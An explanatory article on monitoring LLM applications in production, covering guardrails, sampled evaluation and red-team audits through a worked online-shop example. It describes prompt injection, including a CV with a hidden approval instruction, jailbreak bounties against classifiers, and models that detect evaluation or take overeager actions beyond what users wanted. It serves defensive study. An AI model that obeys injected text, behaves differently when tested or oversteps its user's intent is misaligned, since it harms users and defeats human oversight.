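# Monitoring LLM applications in production: inline guardrails, sampled-traffic evaluation and security audits

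## What are the three layers, and what does each one watch?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies usually combine the model with prompts (standing instructions that accompany every message), retrieved documents, tools and ordinary code to make an LLM application, such as a support assistant, a coding aid or a program that sorts insurance claims. Monitoring in production means checking whether the application still behaves as its makers intended once real people use it.

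Teams commonly monitor LLM applications in three ways. An inline guardrail checks a live request and can block, change or hold it before anyone uses the result. Sampled-traffic evaluation scores a sample of logged responses after delivery to estimate quality. A security audit is a bounded exercise in which testers try to make the application break its rules and report what they find. Practitioners call the attacking part red teaming, whether people, programs or both do it.

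An example with invented figures makes the three layers easier to tell apart. An online shop runs a customer-support assistant that gives 100,000 responses a day. Of these, 20,000 change an order or a ticket (the shop's record of a customer's problem). The team samples 1% of all responses, or 1,000 a day, for scoring.

### One request, from message to log

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to send an order to a new address. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of such a request into eight stages, but a coarser division is enough for the shop.

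A guardrail can inspect the user's message before the model receives it. It can check for a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to do something its rules forbid, such as promising a refund that the shop's policy excludes.

Next the application searches the shop's help pages and adds the closest passages to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the shop correct the assistant by editing a page instead of retraining a model. It also allows prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material the application reads, so an attacker never has to talk to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In its glossary,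 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also uses the term for instructions that the user types in directly and calls the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection", so attack figures from different publications may not cover the same thing.

The application's code then combines the standing instructions, the help pages, the customer's message and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model may return a reply or, as in this case, a proposed tool call, which contains the name of a function, an order number and a new address. Nothing changes until ordinary code carries out the call. Just before that happens is a good place for a guardrail, which can check that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Foundry agent service applies guardrails at this step and again when the tool returns its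 answer.

After the tool call, the order database holds the new address, so checking the reply's wording is too late to stop the change. The warehouse software and any later conversation will rely on that address. A fifth of the shop's responses involve this kind of tool call.

The model then receives the tool's result and writes a reply, which a last guardrail may inspect before the customer reads it. As Zhang and colleagues note, retrieval, planning and tool use may repeat within a single request, so a check on the final reply covers only the last step. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that a satisfactory answer can hide needless tool calls, half-finished tasks or an unsafe action.

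The application should log all of this. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a test and logging system tried on support tickets, records each step separately: the ticket's predicted category and the confidence in it, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the model and its provider, the outcome of the policy check, and whether the ticket should go to a person. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also logging tool-call arguments, refusal reasons and human approvals, and limiting access and retention because the logs hold private data. Sampled-traffic evaluation uses this log, so it is limited by what the log records. If the shop does not record which help pages the model received, nobody scoring a wrong answer can tell whether an outdated page or the model caused it.

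A security audit covers the whole path rather than a fixed point on it. The testers send their own messages to the application, or plant their own material among the documents of a test copy, and see how far these inputs get, including whether they pass the guardrails. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, stresses that red teaming emulates real attacks on the whole system, while a safety benchmark tests only the model.

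### How the layers differ

| Layer | Share of traffic seen | Time available per item | Ability to stop harm | Kind of fault sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline guardrail | Every request on the paths it covers; up to 100,000 responses a day at the shop | Fractions of a second, while the customer waits | Can block, change or hold the item before anyone uses it | Faults visible in a single item: forbidden content, an invalid tool call, a recognisable attack |
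| Sampled-traffic evaluation | A small part; 1% at the shop | Seconds for a program, minutes for a person | None for the response scored; can shorten the life of a continuing fault | Faults visible across many items: falling accuracy, one language doing worse than the rest |
| Security audit | No customer traffic; the testers write their own inputs | Hours or days for one line of attack | None for past attacks; can close a weakness before others exploit it | Weaknesses that appear only when somebody looks for them persistently |

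Most of the other differences follow from the time column. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail built for production use, with a target of 100 milliseconds per check. On a single accelerator (a chip for running AI models), 90% of checks met the target at every load tried, but the slowest 1% exceeded it once the load reached 30 requests a second. The shop's 100,000 responses a day average just over one a second, so computing capacity is unlikely to be its main difficulty, even allowing for busy hours and several checks per response. Waiting time may be a bigger problem, because four checks in a row at 100 milliseconds each would add 0.4 seconds to every reply.

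Scoring after delivery has no such limit, but it takes people a long time. At an invented three minutes per response, they would need 5,000 working hours to read one day's traffic at the shop, and 50 hours to read the sample. Even 50 hours a day is a lot, so teams give much of the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses, and have people do only part of it.

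Seeing all traffic also gives guardrails less of an advantage than the table might suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe guardrails as local controls that each check an input, an output or a short run of actions, without a view of how the stages interact. A guardrail's counts also don't measure how well it works. If the shop's guardrail blocks 2% of messages, the team still does not know how many of those blocks were mistakes. *Persona Guardrail* gives the same caution about its own figures, because measuring error rates requires examples with independently established labels.

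### Where the layers came from

Inline guardrails developed from content filtering, which email services and online forums use to screen what people post, and from input validation, which checks what a visitor types into a web form before a program acts on it. The best-known failure of input validation is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a database then runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and enforces no boundary between them. He thinks prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. Guardrails therefore serve as input validation for LLM applications but can't guarantee the same protection.

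Sampled-traffic evaluation comes from the monitoring of machine-learning systems, such as the models that banks use to spot fraud or shops use to recommend products. Ordinary software monitoring tracks speed, availability and error messages. A learned model can pass all of these checks and still give worse answers than it did last month because the data it receives have changed. Naveed and colleagues call these faults silent failures. The literature is recent, with only two of the 94 sources in their review dating from 2017 or before. Conversation is harder to evaluate than fraud scores, because a fraud prediction eventually turns out right or wrong, while judging whether a support reply was correct and relevant requires interpretation.

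Security audits grew out of penetration testing, in which an owner authorises a simulated attack on a computer system to find its weak points. The term "red team" is older and comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century and, in the United States, to simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the government during the Cold War. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised offshoot of red teaming in computer security. The purpose has since widened, and NIST's glossary now includes the search for unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, even where no attacker is involved.

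### Why tests before release are not enough

Even a good test before release doesn't make monitoring in production unnecessary. One reason is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of confusing two orders on any run. A release test of 500 independent runs would have a 61% chance of missing the fault entirely (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). In production, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

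A larger test would help with that, but not with changes after release. Customers start asking about a product that did not exist when the team wrote its tests. Somebody edits the help pages, or a faulty process replaces new pages with old ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical legal assistant that begins citing superseded case law after such a refresh, which goes unnoticed because nobody tracked the version of the document index. Developers also adjust the prompt, and the company that supplies the model updates it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that prompt and model updates can alter behaviour even when the application's own code has not changed, so a team that repeats its tests only after code changes will miss them.

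*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so models may behave differently in tests than in use. Release tests are still the easiest way to find a fault that appears every time.

### What NIST learned from practitioners

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest official survey of the subject so far. Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, which drew partly on suggestions from three language models. They then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal specialists (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for members of a wider NIST consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250 participants, although these counts add up to 216. The reading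 list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. Security monitoring checks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring checks for violations of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring checks for broad effects on human flourishing.

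These categories sort monitoring by purpose and don't match the three layers one to one. At the shop, guardrails would serve security and compliance, scored samples would serve functionality and part of human factors, and audits would serve mainly security. Operational monitoring would mostly fall to the ordinary tools that track speed and outages. Large-scale impacts hardly fit into any of the layers, so a team can run all three and still leave a lot unwatched.

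The report describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as all "nascent". Participants complained of having no standards to monitor against, and one remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is testimony from people with an interest in the subject, and it cannot show which methods work. The hosts took notes but did not record the sessions. But the review by Naveed and colleagues, which draws on different material, supports this assessment. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

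*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) judges that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of production outputs beyond error rates and response times. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey, 37.3% of organisations said they evaluate live traffic, rising to 44.8% among those with agents already in production. LangChain sells tools for building AI agents, and its respondents are probably keener on evaluation than most, so the true share may well be lower.

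### Monitoring, auditing and a convenient division

A participant at a NIST workshop asked the hosts, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The workshop report lists the question as open. One workable way to distinguish them is by where the inputs come from and whether the work has an end. Monitoring covers the inputs an application receives from real users and documents, for as long as the application runs. In an audit, testers choose the inputs, work within an agreed scope and period, and finish with a report. By this test, guardrails and sampled-traffic evaluation are monitoring, and red teaming is part of auditing.

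The line between audits and monitoring is not always clear. Zhang and colleagues call red teaming episodic by nature, while *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* calls for it to be continuous, and a team could easily schedule an automated attack every night. Those attacks would still count as a series of short audits, because the inputs come from testers. Confusingly, Zhang and colleagues also use the term "audit logging" for keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an incident, which is part of monitoring.

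The division into three layers is a practical convention that no standards body has set, and other authors divide the field differently. *guardscope* sorts earlier work on controls for running agents into five groups: observing behaviour, checking tool traffic, screening content, restricting access, and measuring enforcement. Naveed and colleagues classify monitoring by frequency, as scheduled, real-time or hybrid. They decline to rank these by maturity, because the right choice depends on how serious a failure would be, how soon evidence of it arrives and how much the checks cost. Some checks are hard to place in any scheme. For example, if the shop scored a reply ten seconds after sending it and froze the order before the warehouse packed it, the check would be too late to act as a guardrail on the reply but would still act as one on the parcel.

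## How does an inline guardrail decide what to let through?

Most inline guardrails run a series of checks, starting with the fastest. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, allows under 5 milliseconds for a fixed rule, 15 to 50 for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. If the early checks decide most requests, few customers wait for the slower ones.

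A team can also run all the checks at once. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM guardrail system whose detectors run in parallel, so the total delay is no longer than the slowest detector's. The drawback is that every request then uses the computing power of every check.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Before the model receives a message, the online shop's code can reject it for being too long or look for strings that resemble card numbers. After the model proposes a tool call, other rules can check that the call is correctly formatted, that the order exists and that a refund is under the shop's limit. These rules also keep bad values out of the order database.

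Rules work badly for information with no fixed format. A card number has a set length and a check digit, but a name or home address could be almost any string of words. OneShield therefore has a separate detector that finds 13 kinds of personal information and uses context to determine how sensitive each one is.

Fixed rules can also decide whether to allow many tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the company's coding agent works without asking the user to approve each step. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Edits inside the user's project folder also pass, because version control (software that keeps earlier copies of each file) can undo them. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. The shop could likewise let the assistant look up any order the customer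 owns, but send every change of address to a further check.

Users can write such rules too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

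### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It scores each item, and the guardrail flags the item if the score passes a threshold. One classifier may check the customer's message for signs of a jailbreak, another may check the retrieved pages for prompt injection, and another may check the finished reply for forbidden content.

A guardrail can't detect some faults from the text alone. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) tested guardrails on chatbot answers for refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails often approved claims they couldn't check, such as whether an aid organisation existed. In a demonstration with 35 participants, 90% of verdicts were the same with and without search tools, although the supporting evidence changed more often. OneShield handles factual claims with comparison detectors, which match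 text against a reference collection. The shop could use one to compare a quoted return period with its own returns page.

The team also has to choose what input the classifier gets. In auto mode, it gets the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. These are left out because an explanation might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and injected instructions usually arrive in tool outputs. But without them, if the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

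### A second model for doubtful cases

In a two-stage check, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage re-examines only the flagged items. Auto mode uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and answers with a single yes or no. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and is told to reason before deciding.

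Anthropic tested this two-stage design on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage can't reduce misses because it only checks calls that the first stage flagged. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

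At the same rates, the shop's 20,000 daily changes to orders and tickets would produce about 1,700 false alarms after the first stage and 80 after the second. A support team probably couldn't handle 1,700 a day.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the dangerous action but treated something the user said earlier as permission for it. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but no version improved its performance overall.

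### What happens to a flagged item

Blocking, the simplest action, gives the customer a standard refusal or prevents the tool call from running. Redaction removes only the offending part, such as a card number, and lets the rest through. Arize, another seller of monitoring software, recommends redaction over blocking wherever possible, arguing that blocking a genuine user is often worse than the harm the guardrail prevents.

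A retry returns the item to the model with the reason for the rejection. This suits format errors, and auto mode also uses it for blocked actions, so that a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the session. But unlimited retries would help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Auto mode stops after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

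Holding an item for a person to approve can be unreliable, because people who approve things all day become careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was assessing its own product, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Claude Code's real users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so the kind of request seems to matter a great deal.

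The shop would do better to hold only flagged changes for review. Assuming, for illustration, that each takes three minutes, a person could review the day's 80 in four hours, and enough of them might be real problems to keep that person alert.

### When the check itself fails

A check can time out, crash or return something unreadable. The application must then either let the item through (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Splunk advises teams to choose before the first outage. It recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and failing open for minor ones, such as adjusting tone.

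At the shop, a half-hour outage at average load would affect about 2,080 responses, of which about 420 would change a record. The shop could hold those 420 in a queue and let the other replies through, so most customers would notice nothing. It would need an alarm for such outages, because a check that silently fails open looks the same as one that finds no problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report learning, while developing Anthropic's guardrails, that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

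### Thresholds and rare attacks

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent messages. The share of flagged messages that are real attacks depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are in the traffic.

Suppose that 10 of the shop's 100,000 daily requests are attacks and that the guardrail catches 90% of them (both figures are invented). With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 50 innocent requests, so nine of its 59 flags, or 15%, are real. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, it flags about 380 innocent requests, and only 2% of its flags are real. If someone sent 1,000 attacks in a day, the guardrail with the 0.05% rate would flag 900 of them and still only about 50 innocent requests, so 95% of its flags would be real even though the guardrail hadn't changed.

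Overall accuracy hides all this, since a guardrail that flagged nothing would be right on 99.99% of the shop's ordinary traffic. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, instead uses a formula for the average cost per item:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the base rate, FA the false positive rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch all ten attacks on the shop instead of nine, but raise false alarms from 50 to 380. By this formula, the change is worthwhile only if one missed attack is worse than 330 false alarms. A stolen shipment of laptops might be that bad, while a rude reply probably isn't, so it makes sense to set a stricter threshold for order changes than for ordinary answers.

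The formula gives odd results if a team doesn't choose λ carefully. When harmful content made up 5% of traffic or less, the model that scored best among those Hu tested missed 54% of it. The model raised few false alarms, and this mattered more than its misses because there was so little harmful content to miss. A higher λ favoured models that missed less.

Once the team has chosen a tolerable false positive rate, it can set the threshold with labelled examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a method called conformal risk control for this. Each response gets a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below the threshold. The team tries different thresholds on n safe examples and picks the highest one that satisfies

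(n / (n + 1)) × observed false alarm rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target rate.

The added 1/(n + 1) allows for bad luck in a small sample. Because of this term, the shop would need at least 1,999 safe examples to meet a target as strict as 0.05%, even if none caused a false alarm. The guarantee holds only on average, and only while live traffic resembles the examples. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that limits the chance of exceeding the target, but this version typically needs more examples.

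### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one of its guardrails, which covers only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version. Its developers wrote plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, generated synthetic training examples from those rules, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

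Testers later found ways past this guardrail that relied on its input and output classifiers working separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request. An innocent-looking phrase in a response may look suspicious when read with the request. The new classifier was more robust but needed 50% more compute than the older pair.

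To cut the cost, a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive to run, was added in front of the main one. It checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the main classifier. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total cost, because running it on all traffic costs more than running the main one on a tenth of it. Further savings therefore had to come from a cheaper first stage.

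The answer was a probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

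The probe was hard to train because it has to score each token as it arrives, but the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. The developers weighted the training towards the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe incurred little penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as the main classifier. The two together did better than either alone because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

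In the final version, the probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the main classifier. The verdict then combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (older classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
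| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers could earn up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

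The ranking is plausible, but it rests on few vulnerabilities. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This estimate treats queries as independent, which a persistent tester's queries are not. The versions also guarded different Claude models. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

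The final version's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. The new architecture accounts for only a small part of the 87% drop that Anthropic reports from the original 0.38%, because the older design, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their comparison, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower.

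The 3.5 in the last column means 3.5% of the cost of the older classifiers. Anthropic puts the cost relative to the guarded model at about 1%, calculated for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The shop can copy the two-stage design, but it should not expect the same error rates. Weapons questions are rare in ordinary traffic and fairly distinct from it, while a guardrail enforcing "don't promise refunds outside the policy" has to pick out violations among thousands of similar conversations. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a company usually lacks if it uses a model through another firm's service.

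### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Many assistants display a reply word by word as the model produces it. A guardrail that waits for the full text prevents this, so some monitors score the text as it grows and can stop it partway. The user may already have read the opening before the monitor stops the reply. Tool calls are easier to check because the application can wait for the complete call before running it.

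Schirmer and colleagues tested such monitors on step-by-step math solutions and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. A single fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More complicated statistical monitors caught more of them, but much later.

The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of statistics. A model trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly all the harmful replies in its test set. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, caught fewer than 80% in the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no extra computation, the probability that the writing model had assigned to each token. At a target false-alarm rate of 30%, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate scoring model caught more than 90%. Anthropic's probe also needs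 almost no extra computation and did far better, although it had training data for its task and looked for a different kind of fault.

The false-alarm targets in that comparison ranged from 5% to 50%. Even a 5% rate would interrupt 5,000 of the shop's replies every day, so we can learn little from these results about how such monitors perform at rates a business could accept.

### How guardrails compare in independent tests

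Developers usually report good results for their own guardrails, but independent results are more mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% correctly overall, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on the 145 prompts Young wrote for the test. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets. Two of the ten models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

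Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guardrails' training data, which would explain the gap. But the new prompts may just have been harder, since they framed requests in professional settings that the public collections don't emphasise. Either way, a score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to how a guardrail will handle new attacks.

Hu compared general-purpose language models with dedicated guardrail models on about 1,400 English items, half of them harmful. The general models varied widely, and one flagged 85% of the harmless items. All four dedicated guardrails had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50.2%.

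The two studies disagree about Llama Guard 3. Hu's figure means that it caught about 65% of harmful items, while in Young's test none of the Llama Guard models caught more than 21.8%. The studies used different prompts and methods. Young wrote instructions for each model and interpreted the text of its reply, while Hu used each guardrail's native verdict. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall (the share of unsafe items caught) than precision (the share of flags that were correct), the reverse of Hu's result. A team that relied on only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong product.

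None of these false positive rates would apply to a shop either, so the team has to measure the rate on its own traffic. Some benchmarks deliberately include harmless items that resemble harmful ones. Most questions about parcels don't, so these benchmarks can overstate the shop's rate. Small tests can understate it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports one false alarm among 238 harmless items for its own guardrail, or 0.42%, compared with 5.88% for a traditional classifier and 35.71% for a model without task-specific training. One in 238 is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, which at the shop would mean 2,300 false alarms a day instead of 420.

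Hu also tested whether a model's confidence can identify the items that need human review. When the least confident half of the items went to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for the best model, but only from about 32% to 25% for the model that gained least. A team should test how well confidence predicts errors before relying on it to decide which items to hold.

Waiting times depend mostly on whether the guardrail reasons before it answers. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that direct classification took about 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds per input for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports times of 7.45 and 11.55 seconds for guardrails that reason first. If the shop sent 5% of its traffic to a check that took 7.45 seconds, the average delay would rise by 0.37 seconds, but 5,000 customers a day would wait the full 7.45 seconds.

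Performance can also fall in languages other than English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guardrail with strong English scores may do much worse in languages it hasn't been tested in, and checks for this with about 29,000 prompt-response pairs in 17 languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists several benchmarks with similar findings, though these mostly concern the models' own safety training rather than separate guardrails. Pakzad found that guardrails gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. If the shop serves customers in several languages, it should measure false alarms and misses separately for each, because a good average could hide a language in which the guardrail barely works.

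### Do guardrails annoy users and still leak?

Critics say guardrails annoy honest users while determined attackers get through anyway, and there is evidence for both complaints. Auto mode still misses about 17% of overeager actions, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

Moving a classifier's threshold trades false positives against false negatives, but a better classifier can reduce both. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.050%, down from 0.073% for the rebuilt older version, and the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters. Red teaming can also help improve a classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught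 about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

How much a guardrail helps also depends on the model it protects. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Against Anthropic's newest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none with it, so the guardrail had almost nothing left to stop. The shop could run the same comparison on a test copy of its assistant, with each guardrail on and off, and drop any check that stops almost nothing but delays every reply.

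## What happens to stored data when responses are not checked first?

If an unchecked response puts a bad value in a database, the value stays there, and other programs and later conversations use it as fact, whereas a bad chat reply usually does harm only once, to the customer who reads it.

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported a case from a London doctors' practice. Annie, an AI tool that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents, produced one that wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease for a healthy man in his twenties. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also included drug doses and the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff spotted the mistake and began correcting it but, after a distraction, saved the original version. The man was later invited to a diabetic eye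 screening, presumably because of the false entry. The error was discovered when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

A wrong delivery address at the online shop would spread in the same way. The warehouse would print it on a label, and the invoicing software would copy it. If the assistant also mentioned it in a ticket note, the note would be added to the search index, which the application uses to find documents. The assistant may also keep the address in its memory, the notes it keeps about a customer between conversations, and use it again months later.

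### How quickly bad records build up

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's 20,000 daily changes to orders and tickets are wrong (an invented rate). That makes 100 bad records a day and 1,400 after two weeks. If three other systems copy each record, there are 5,600 wrong entries to find, including the originals.

If format checks stop 60 of each day's 100 bad writes, the other 40 are still stored, and their form doesn't distinguish them from the 19,900 correct writes made each day. After two weeks, the store holds 560 of these bad writes, or 2,240 entries including the copies.

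Stored errors can also cause new ones. If an order record contains a wrong address and the assistant uses it to book a collection, a check that compares the booking with the record will pass.

How much an inline guardrail can stop depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault in the write | Example at the shop | What an inline check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | A missing order number, or an explanation wrapped around the data | Nearly everything, because ordinary code can test the format exactly |
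| Right format, false value | A refund of 15.30 recorded as 153.00 | Values that break a rule or differ from a source the check can read |
| Personal data or injected instructions | A card number copied into a ticket note | Most data with a fixed format; names, health details and disguised instructions only some of the time |

### Faults of format

Applications usually ask the model for data in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. A schema lists the fields that must be present and the kind of value each may hold. If the output breaks the schema, the program that reads it may crash, which someone will notice. Other programs may insert a blank value and keep running, so the error can go unnoticed.

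Changing a prompt can be enough to cause format faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, from January 2026, tested the effect of adding general-purpose advice to a prompt. In the original run, Llama 3 passed all 20 data-extraction tasks without the advice and 18 with it. A later run with 30 cases had the opposite result. Adding the advice raised Llama 3 from no passes to 28, and Qwen 2.5, another small model, from four to 30. Most of the failures with the original prompt were malformed or had formatting marks or explanations around the JSON.

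The 30 cases were built on the original 20, yet Llama 3's starting score fell from perfect to zero. The scoring or the starting prompt probably changed between the runs, so the two results are hard to compare. The second run also tested whether answers cited their sources in the required form. With the improved prompt, passes fell from 19 to 16 for Llama 3 and from 26 to 16 for Qwen 2.5. Both models are small and had one attempt per case, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other systems. But a prompt edit that fixes one output rule can break another, so the shop should rerun its format tests after every edit.

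### Constrained generation

A prompt only requests a format. Constrained generation enforces it by limiting which tokens the model can emit. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program works out which tokens the schema allows at that point, sets the probability of the others to zero and rescales the rest:

q(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens), if t is allowed; otherwise q(t) = 0.

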